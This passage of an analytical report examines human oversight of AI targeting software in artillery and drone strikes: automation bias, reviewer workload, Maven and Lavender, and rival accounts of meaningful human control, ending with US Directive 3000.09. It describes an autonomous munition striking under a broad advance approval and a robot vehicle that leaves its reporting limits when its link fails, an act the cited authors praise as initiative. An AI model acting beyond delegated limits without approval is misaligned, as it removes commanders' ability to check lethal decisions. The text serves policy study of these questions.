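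There is also evidence that professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave paid online participants tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four that found none used experts on tasks that suited their expertise, and similar studies that did find bias found much less of it. A trained drone reviewer has stronger reasons to look carefully than a paid online participant, because the reviewer's own side may be in the picture.

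Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. More accurate software could therefore produce fewer wrong cues but make reviewers less likely to catch those that remain.

### A minute for each cue

Suppose software sends a command post 120 cues an hour and a proper check takes one minute. Checking them all would take two reviewers working without pause. The post would need a third, because cues come in bunches and people need breaks. A single reviewer would have to limit each check to 30 seconds, or would fall behind and check vehicles that had already moved.

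Reviewers also tire. Hua and colleagues note that human performance declines with time on a task, and that lack of sleep does not affect computers. Their experiment took participants about 22 minutes on average, and the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so neither measured how well people check cues hours into a night shift.

The number of targets can grow much faster than the number of staff checking them. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. If each check took one minute, 1,000 checks would take about 17 hours of work and 5,000 would take about 83, or more than ten eight-hour shifts.

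Errors that get past the reviewer also add up. In the earlier example, a drone passed over 1,000 objects, and the software produced 35 right cues and about 48 wrong ones. If the reviewer approves all the right ones, the result depends on how many wrong ones they stop:

| Wrong cues the reviewer stops | Wrong cues approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 41% |
| 80% | about 10 | 22% |
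| 95% | about 2 | 6% |

A reviewer who stops four in five errors helps, but more than one in five of the targets they approve is still wrong. If the same reviewer also rejected a fifth of the correct cues, 28 of the 35 would remain, and the share of approvals that were wrong would rise to 26 per cent.

The share also depends on how many of the objects on the ground are military vehicles. Over the farmland in the earlier example, where 10 of the 1,000 objects were military vehicles, the software produced 7 right cues and about 50 wrong ones. A reviewer who stopped 80 per cent of the wrong cues would approve about 10 wrong ones and 7 right ones.

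### Two people looking at one picture

A second reviewer could greatly reduce these errors. If the second person stops 80 per cent of the wrong cues the first one approved, only about 2 of the original 48 get through, and wrong approvals fall from 22 to 5 per cent. But this assumes that the two people make mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they share one camera's view. In the worst case, the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, and wrong approvals stay at 22 per cent.

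A second look at the same picture helps most when the first reviewer was tired or hurried, and much less when the picture lacks the necessary information. The first reviewer's check of the software has the same limit, since both work from the same picture. The reviewer does have some independent knowledge, such as what farm vehicles in the area look like, but needs time to use it.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, a legal argument that presents no measurements, Villar contends that software which turns data into a finished target profile deprives the approver of the context needed to judge whether the attack is lawful. This is a serious problem for a commander who sees only a label, a priority and an approve button. It is less serious in Ukraine's Delta system, where the commander can open the original image or message the crew if there is time. Military Times reports that Maven also used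 Anthropic's Claude model to draft legal justifications for strikes. An officer who starts with a written case for attacking may need to make an extra effort to look for reasons not to.

People can also adopt the software's biases. In the three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants relied too much on a biased AI, and those who had worked with it could keep making its errors after they stopped receiving its help. A reviewer who has spent months with software that labels every large green vehicle "military" might apply the same rule when the software is off. That reviewer's unaided opinion would then be less independent than it seems.

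Agreement between a person and the software can be misleading. Participants in Holbrook's study became 16 per cent more confident on average when the robot agreed with them, even though its opinions were random. If a commander hears that both the software and the reviewer identified an enemy truck, they should ask whether the reviewer saw the software's label first.

### Reports from real operations

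In 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two friendly-fire incidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame failures in the automated tracking and in the system meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an error in an automated aid began a chain of human and machine failures in an organisation that routinely favoured the automatic settings.

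The incidents show that a trained crew can fail to stop a fatal machine error. They do not show how often automation bias occurs, because accident records leave out the occasions when crews noticed a mistake and held fire. The crews also had less freedom to wait than a fire support officer usually has. A crew facing what looks like an incoming missile may have only seconds to decide, while a battery can usually wait for another look at a parked truck.

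In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets, reported that Israel's Lavender system marked suspected militants in Gaza for attack. Unnamed intelligence officers told them that the human check often took about 20 seconds and mainly confirmed that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

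Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, judge that reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They suggest that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, whoever set that level would have made the main decision, but it would still be unclear how well anyone checked individual names. Outsiders would need the review logs and later findings about each target to find out. A 20-second average might appeal to a busy headquarters, since one person could check 120 cues in 40 minutes, but even if confirmed, it would measure only the speed of the checks.

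A smaller piece of evidence is the experience of one US Army artillery targeter, described by Manson and recounted by GZERO Media. He began as a sceptic, came to trust the software and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why it had flagged each target. The account gives no figure for how many of the accepted targets were wrong. If nearly all were right, frequent acceptance was reasonable, but the targeter could not easily have known whether they were.

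### Maven in Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) tried to measure how Maven's recognition software affected civilians. The United States introduced the software at a base in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the comparison between the two years before and the two years after.

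| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came with the rise in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance, because with so few strikes, a difference of that size would appear roughly one time in five even if the underlying risk had not changed.

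Software meant to find more targets faster would be expected to increase the number of strikes, but the Trump administration had also changed the rules shortly before. It declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

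According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the recording method may have changed partway through the second period. The US military also disputes the recorded deaths. US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of airstrikes and raids in more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020).

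This before-and-after comparison cannot show that Maven caused the extra deaths. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used the software, and Bot Mutiny quotes the article as conceding that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". The figures are evidence against any claim that civilian harm fell after Maven arrived, but harm might have risen even more without it. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not.

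### The case for the software

Supporters of the software have strong evidence that it helps people who are short of time. Hua and colleagues found the largest gains when participants had only two seconds to look. Software also examines the last frame of a shift as thoroughly as the first, and it can monitor feeds that nobody has time to open.

The software sometimes catches what people miss. In the recorded strike video described earlier, Maven detected the shepherd in under a second. Former officials told Albergotti (2026) that people had missed the school in Minab. According to the article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, AI would be unlikely to make that error. Software that compares satellite images could plausibly catch such errors, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented the strike.

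Detecting more potential targets can also lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the attack killed two men and that a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was right, people misjudged the vehicle as a threat after the software had correctly detected it.

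On average, people who had the face-matching system's help did worse than the system alone, partly because they struggled to correct its mistakes. Hua and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people overruled correct decisions and so created new errors. These findings raise a harder question for anyone who favours human review, because they might seem to show that the reviewer is a hindrance.

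This argument holds only where the machine is more accurate than people and the image contains the information needed to decide. In the Pentagon figures given earlier, human analysts were more accurate than Maven at identifying objects. Deciding whether two photographs show the same face is also a narrower task than deciding whether a truck is a lawful target. A reviewer who refuses a strike because a family has come home may be using information that the recognition software did not have.

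Software could also free people to spend longer on difficult cases. Suppose 90 of the 120 hourly cues are easy and take 20 seconds each. Two reviewers would spend 30 minutes of their combined two hours on these, leaving three minutes for each of the other 30 cues. This depends on identifying the easy cues correctly, and a wrong cue with a high confidence score may look easy.

There is good evidence that software saves labour. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which a US Army corps using Maven needed about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. It is harder to find evidence that commanders use the saved labour to check targets more carefully. Maven's growth from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day suggests that commanders may use it to process more targets.

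### Which remedies help

The West Point study gives some support for training, although it did not test a particular course. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country results are a reason for caution, because people with a moderate background in AI deferred to it most. Their study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of a lesson. An army that gives its reviewers a short introduction to AI should still test whether they catch more errors afterwards, not just whether they feel more confident.

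Telling reviewers how well the developers tested the system also affects their behaviour. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. This is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so it gave the cadets no good reason to switch more often.

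A minimum review time would block approval until a set number of seconds had passed. The closest test here is Hua's comparison of viewing times, which set a maximum instead of a minimum. People depended less on the system when they had ten seconds than when they had two, but its errors still lowered their accuracy. A reviewer can also let the timer run while looking at something else. A minimum time is therefore more useful for preventing the very fastest approvals than for proving that someone really checked.

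Another remedy is to hide the software's label until the reviewer has entered their own. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments, found that performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Deciding first does not fully solve the problem, because many participants in the aircraft, drone and face-matching experiments described above answered first and still switched to follow wrong advice. Targeting software usually shows its coloured box from the start, so those experiments may understate how much it sways reviewers. Hiding the box would slow the review, because the reviewer would have to search the image unaided.

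None of those experiments tested a second human reviewer. A second review would add a moderate amount of work if it covered only the cues the first reviewer had approved. In the example with 83 cues, a first reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones approves about 45. At 120 cues an hour, about 64 an hour would need a second check, which would take slightly more than one extra full-time reviewer.

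*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* cites the best evidence for independent judgement. Researchers mathematically combined the judgements of an algorithm and one trained facial examiner, who had not seen the algorithm's answer, and the pair achieved perfect accuracy on the test. A targeting staff could copy part of this by requiring the reviewer and the software to reach the same identification separately, and by sending disagreements to someone with another source, such as a second drone or intercepted radio traffic. Even if the reviewer and the software both identified a vehicle as a truck, someone would still have to find out who was using it.

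An army could test its reviewers by replaying recorded drone video in training, including some cues it knows are wrong and some vehicles the software missed. It should run the test at the start and end of a long shift, and count correct cues rejected as well as wrong ones approved.

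## What counts as meaningful human control

Even after testing its reviewers thoroughly, an army may not know how much a person must understand, or be able to change, before an attack counts as that person's decision. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have debated this for more than a decade, mostly under the heading of "meaningful human control", a proposed standard requiring people to have enough knowledge, time and power to govern each use of force. Most accept that people should keep some control, but they disagree about what "enough" means, and some doubt that the standard should apply to each strike.

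### How the phrase spread

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which criticized British policy. A minister had just assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire without asking would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if someone could show that the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 pointed out that somebody sets the mission parameters of every autonomous weapon, so if that were enough for human control, the minister's promise would not rule out any of them.

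The group asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks and set three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

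"Meaningful human control" was a major theme of a May 2014 Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that the words "over individual attacks" were being dropped from the phrase, so it could mean control over the weapon system, over its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack. These demands are very different, since a commander who can switch off a drone controls the weapon system but may never have considered the particular truck it hits.

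This looseness probably helped the phrase spread. Article 36 (2016) presents it as a starting point for negotiation and bases it on two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack. Few governments would be willing to deny either in public. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) recount in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and that 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against offensive weapons beyond such control. But the premises settle only the extreme cases. They leave open how much an officer has to understand and how long one decision remains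 valid.

The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Campaigners have kept the older idea, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots still wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Article 36 had expected disputes over the adjective and thought them a distraction. If "meaningful" is replaced with "appropriate" or "necessary", somebody still has to spell out which elements of control an attack requires. The same is true of "appropriate human judgment", the standard in United States policy.

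### The rival accounts

One way to define control is to look at weapons that armies already use without controversy. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) compares two people who both depend on machines for their information. One sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. The other is a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Unlike the person in the room, who makes no judgment, the pilot has control because they use the sensor data and their knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful.

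Horowitz and Scharre derive three components from such cases:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

Some accounts of meaningful human control do not expect one person to know everything. They allow the person who releases a weapon to rely on a colleague who chose the target, as long as that trust is not blind.

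Article 36's later list overlaps with theirs. The organisation asks for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Its distinctive claim is that people must make a fresh legal judgement for every attack, because the legal duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". One attack can include several explosions and targets, but it must have some limits in space and time. Otherwise an army could call a whole offensive a single attack and assess its legality only once. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will encourage armies to define an attack this broadly.

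Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, think that an operator can be present and able to intervene without influencing the part of the process that matters morally. They adapt a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people have the control needed to be responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person whose severe phobia stops them from going outside to help someone, even though they see a good reason to, lacks this control.

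For people who act through machines, the theory yields two conditions. The first is called tracking. The people and machines together must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human moral reasons. This depends on what would happen if the facts were different. If *P* means "children are at the target", the system tracks *P* only if both of these hold:

- If *P* were true, the system would indicate that children were there.
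- If *P* were false, the system would not indicate it.

The attack must then change to match the reasons. A system that detects the children and attacks anyway does not respond to the reason for holding fire. Good test results do not prove that a system tracks the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

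The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the design or use of the system who understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility. That person may have acted much earlier, just as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that the account suits systems with many designers and users, only some of whom must meet the conditions.

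Ekelhof also looks beyond the operator, but starts from military practice. The ICRC blog's *Autonomous weapons* gives the example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, staff have approved the target, estimated a low risk to civilians and recommended satellite-guided bombs. The pilot flies to the release area, and the bomb's computer suggests when to release it. The pilot probably never sees the compound and at no point makes a legal assessment. Ekelhof argues that control is distributed among many people at different stages, so whether this pilot exercises meaningful control may be the wrong question. The better question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions.

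The ICRC focuses on limiting how armies use autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, understand or explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target, the area, duration and scale of operation, and the situations of use, together with effective human supervision and a way to intervene or switch the weapon off. In its 2021 position, it suggests allowing only targets that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. It says that limits on area and time help to "enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". These proposals are close to much current practice, since autonomous weapons today typically attack missiles, radars or warships, and a person supervises almost all of them.

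Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving the method to them. A commander would give a machine its mission's purpose, its limits and the events it must report, and the machine would act by itself within those bounds. They argue against control on practical grounds, because continuous control depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. Devitt (2023) had earlier used the term in *Meaningful Human Command* for the related idea of directives that set out, before deployment, what a weapon may do in various situations. Devitt modelled these on advance care directives, in which patients settle their future treatment.

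### Three versions of the farmhouse strike

To test these accounts, suppose that the vehicle 40 metres from the farmhouse belongs to a dairy and the family is at home, but nobody in the targeting chain knows either fact yet.

In the live-video version, software marks the vehicle, and the approver watches the drone's video and can ask for another pass before ordering six shells. In the label-only version, the approver sees only the words "enemy truck", a set of coordinates and an approve button. In the advance-approval version, a commander decides at 6 a.m. that a loitering munition may attack any military truck in a two-by-three-kilometre area until noon. At 11 a.m. the munition classifies the dairy's vehicle as a military truck and dives at it without further approval.

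None of these writers discusses the case, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | Live video | Label only | Advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Control, if the approver understands the surroundings and the shells' effects | No control | No control, because one approval covers many attacks |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Control, on the same condition | Control only if the approver has good grounds to rely on others' checks | Possible in an area without civilians, but not here |
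| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control only if the video would reveal a civilian truck or a family | Control only if someone's earlier check would have revealed them | Control only if the munition would hold back for them |
| Ekelhof | Control, shared with those who planned | Control if the organisation did the checks | Depends on the planning and on what it left to the munition |
| ICRC limits | Do not apply | Do not apply | Breached, because civilians live there |
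| Hepworth and colleagues | Control, perhaps more than necessary | Acceptable within clear delegated limits | Acceptable if the limits are clear and the munition keeps to them |

Even the live-video version can fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. If a tarpaulin covers the milk tank, the approver sees the same picture and makes the same decision whether the truck carries milk or mortar shells. The decision is conscious and careful, but it does not depend on the most important fact, the cargo. Control also falls short on Horowitz and Scharre's account, because the approver lacks enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful. A longer look at the same picture would not help, but a second pass that shows the tank would satisfy both accounts.

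Article 36 has become stricter about the software's part in such cases. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules. They want those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. Under such rules, an approver who studied the truck and its surroundings could still argue that the cue was only a prompt, but an approver who only glanced at the video to confirm the coloured box could not.

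The ICRC's limits do not cover the first two versions because its paper deals with autonomous weapons, and in those versions the software only advises. An army could therefore respect all of those limits and still approve strikes based on labels alone. The ICRC addresses decision-support software in a separate submission to the UN. As the earlier edition of its paper explains, it also insists that people determine the lawfulness of any attack they plan, decide on or carry out, a duty that applies to shells as much as to drones.

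Article 36 and Ekelhof differ most on the version in which the approver sees only a label. For Article 36, the approver is the person at the fire button, who doesn't know why the truck was suggested or what surrounds it. The pilot Ekelhof describes had little more information, but the mission was routine and many people had examined it.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Article 36 accepts that information can come from other people and machines, provided that someone understands the goal, the weapon and the surroundings together and can make an informed judgement. For the compound, someone at headquarters had that understanding before take-off. In the farmhouse case, the reviewer knew what the truck looked like, a clerk had recorded the house as abandoned, and the fire direction centre knew how widely the shells would scatter. If nobody put these facts together, control was missing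 rather than distributed among these people, and Ekelhof's approach to the strike should lead to the same conclusion.

There is still disagreement about when humans must exercise control. *Operationalising human control*, a Grounded Curiosity article on limits for autonomous weapons, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. This is right about a truck or a family, which can move within minutes, but too strict for a military compound that has stood in the same place for years, where a check from the previous week may still be valid.

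In the advance-approval version, five of the six accounts give different reasons to refuse or hesitate. Article 36 would treat the morning's order as permission for a series of attacks, each of which needs its own judgement. The ICRC would require an advance assessment of every possible strike in the whole area until noon, which no commander can make at 6 a.m. for farmland where people live and work. Horowitz and Scharre set no maximum area or time, so they could accept the same order for an abandoned road at the front. At least 30 countries use automatic defences against incoming missiles and other sudden attacks, and Horowitz and Scharre consider these to be under human control even though nobody approves each shot. For Ekelhof, much depends on what the staff learned about the area before the order.

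Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not object in principle to approval in advance. The problem with this munition is that it recognizes a truck by its shape and would attack whether the truck belonged to an army or a dairy. If engineers built one that reliably held back when the truck belonged to a dairy or a family was in the yard, the tracking condition could be met without anyone approving the strike. This would still not satisfy Article 36, because no person would have judged that attack.

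Another difficulty with the philosophical account is deciding whose reasons the munition should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful control while it pursues bad goals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter reading, on which the system must respond to the reasons that ought to count, not only to those that motivate the person in charge. If the commander wants trucks destroyed quickly and does not care about the farm, a munition that does exactly what the commander wants fails the stricter test.

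Meaningful human command is the most permissive account here, because a commander could order the munition to report any truck within 100 metres of a house and attack the others. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues treat the vehicle's decision as good initiative.

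Acting without checking first when the link is lost may well be good initiative in an evacuation, where waiting could kill the patient. In a strike, the same freedom would let a munition attack a truck on which it was supposed to request a decision. The commander could order it to hold fire whenever it cannot report, but then the crew would lose the attack whenever the enemy jammed the link, which is the problem this freedom was meant to solve. The evacuation example does not show how to avoid this choice with a weapon.

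### Too vague, and too strict for artillery

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seems to solve a problem while leaving it untouched. Article 36 replies that this misses the point, because the word "meaningful" marks what states still have to negotiate. The law of war also contains other standards that nobody can reduce to a formula. Article 36 observed in an earlier paper that no rule fixes the point at which expected civilian harm becomes excessive, and that commanders have to make a moral judgement.

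The comparison with proportionality helps only up to a point, because states have written proportionality into a treaty and their officers have practice in applying it, and neither is true of meaningful human control. The term's vagueness also matters more in some cases than in others. An approver who pressed the button like the person with the light bulb would fail to exercise meaningful control under every account. But the accounts disagree about the advance approval, so a government could choose whichever one suited it and announce that its weapons were under human control. A treaty could prevent this by setting maximum areas and times for particular kinds of weapon. The ICRC's proposals name the right variables but do not set numerical limits.

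Another criticism is that soldiers have seldom had the control that campaigners demand. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult. Ordinary artillery meets neither requirement, since the gun crew does not know what else is in the target area and nobody can stop a shell in flight.

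This is a good objection to the 2014 proposal, which would rule out ordinary shells. It is much weaker against Article 36, which asks for adequate information instead of complete awareness and places the duty on those who plan and decide. The gun crew's ignorance therefore does not matter if the commander knows enough. Article 36 also considers a chance to intervene more important the longer a weapon operates by itself. In similar surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area and for a longer time is less predictable, so people have less control over it.

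In the farmhouse example, if all six shells land within 100 metres of the truck, they fall in an area of about 0.03 square kilometres, roughly a minute after firing. The advance approval covers six square kilometres for six hours, which is about 190 times the area for 360 times as long. An officer who orders the shells can form a fair idea of who is in the smaller area and who might enter it within a minute. So artillery's history shows that control can end when the gun fires, but it gives little support to an approval that lasts six hours.

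### Accuracy and dignity

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two views of why meaningful human control should be required. In the first, it is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. In the second, it is a separate legal requirement, and a weapon that failed it would be illegal even if an army could use it while complying with every other rule. The choice between these views matters most if machines become better than people at judging whom they may lawfully attack.

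The argument from accuracy starts from the fact that human approvers get tired, hurry and miss things. Maven detected the shepherd far faster than the analyst did, and some sensor-fuzed shells reject objects of the wrong shape. Suppose that human approvers mistakenly approve an attack on a civilian vehicle in 10 of every 100 strikes, and that a future machine would make the same mistake in 4. Requiring a human decision would then lead to attacks on six more civilian vehicles per 100 strikes, perhaps killing the people in them. Anyone who defends that requirement has to explain what justifies the additional losses. Horowitz and Scharre make a related practical point, that states are unlikely to adopt a definition of meaningful human control that rules out uncontroversial weapons, including some that make civilian casualties less likely.

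Some states claim that AI targeting could protect civilians. Guyot and Moyes reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm people have actually suffered. Conflicting reports about Israel's Lavender system show that their description of the human checks is open to dispute. Their point about the number of attacks is stronger. With the invented rates above, the more accurate machine harms fewer civilians only if the army makes fewer than two and a half times as many strikes. Alleged US strikes in Somalia rose 2.4 times in the two years after Maven arrived, although the change in the rules of engagement may explain much of that.

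For the argument to hold, the 4 per cent would also have to measure how often the software attacks a truck that is not a lawful target. Developers usually report how well it recognises a truck instead, and no published figure for a military system comes close to establishing that error rate. Still, both replies depend on present facts, and they would lose their force if an army kept the number of strikes constant and proved that its machine harmed fewer civilians.

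Other opponents of delegation would not change their minds even then. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe them as holding that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control a human being's life and death, however advanced the machine is, and name the Holy See among them. These opponents usually appeal to human dignity, arguing that taking a life is so serious that someone who understands what death is and could refuse to kill should weigh the decision. Software compares sensor readings with a profile without any such understanding. On this view, when software selects a person to kill, nobody has given that life the consideration it was owed, even if the person was a lawful target. Greater accuracy changes who is killed but does not answer the objection, because software still makes the choice.

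Article 36 gives another reason for human control, which is that the rules of war have moral force partly because the people who follow them could have chosen to break them. A program that stays within its settings has not chosen to comply. Guyot and Moyes argue that the danger begins earlier, when AI systems treat whole populations as objects to process and label for possible attack.

The dignity argument's weak point is that war has rarely given its victims such consideration. A shell that falls on a trench kills soldiers whom no gunner ever saw, and the family in the farmhouse would be no better off killed by a tired officer's mistake than by a program's. Defenders can reply that the officer at least decided to fire at that place and had to face the likelihood of killing whoever was there. That is a fair reply in the case of the six shells, but the commander who approved attacks on trucks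 all morning also made a decision and knew that drivers would die. Defenders who condemn only the commander's decision have to say that it was too general to count as consideration for anyone in particular. They therefore need to explain how much one human decision can cover, which is the question that divides Article 36 from Hepworth and colleagues.

The argument's force also depends on the target. It gives little reason to object to a munition that destroys an unoccupied radar, and it applies most directly to weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban outright. A truck falls in between, because the software selects a vehicle but the strike kills its driver. Not all defenders of meaningful control accept the argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on a theory in which delegating a decision to a machine does not by itself end human responsibility.

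Whether humans must control each strike individually is a separate question from whether human control matters for its own sake. Someone who cares only about results may still want a person to approve every strike, because circumstances change and a fresh look catches errors. A single approval for four tanks standing alone in a field may be acceptable to someone who cares about dignity, since the commander had those crews in mind.

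Both camps could also accept software that can stop an attack but never start one. In the example with 100 strikes, a program that blocked six of the ten wrongful ones would leave four, the same number as with the fully automatic machine, and a person would still have approved every strike. The program would also block some lawful strikes, which the army would have to accept.

An army that wants to remove the person after that needs a reason other than accuracy. Hepworth and colleagues offer two: speed and the ability to keep fighting when the enemy jams the link. On speed, Grounded Curiosity replies that armies may have to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed, which could mean losing some engagements against an opponent who does not wait. Striking a truck parked beside a house rarely requires acting faster than a person can, but stopping an incoming missile does, which is why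 automatic missile defence has been easier to accept even under strict accounts of human control.

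## National rules and treaty negotiations

American policy also treats missile defence as a special case. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most weapons that select their own targets, but exempts many automatic defences. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the directive did not radically change the 2012 version it replaced, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

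Other governments have their own policies, and diplomats in Geneva have discussed international rules for 13 years. These policies and talks deal almost entirely with weapons, whereas most of the software in drone-assisted artillery is only advisory.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if its operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to having a human in the loop, and operator-supervised ones to having a human on the loop.

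The Pentagon's directive requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

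The other requirements are more specific. Every weapon must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must show a trained operator what the weapon will do, what the operator has to do, and how to switch functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing.

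This last rule requires the weapon to act as the commander intends but does not limit what the commander may intend. In one version of the farmhouse case, a commander allowed a munition to attack military trucks across six square kilometres until noon. That order could satisfy the rule as long as the munition stayed inside the area and stopped on time. It might still violate the law of war, which the directive requires commanders to follow.

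Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the tests were realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the surroundings or the kinds of target requires a new review. Maven was less accurate in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, which shows why a change of surroundings should require one.

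Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

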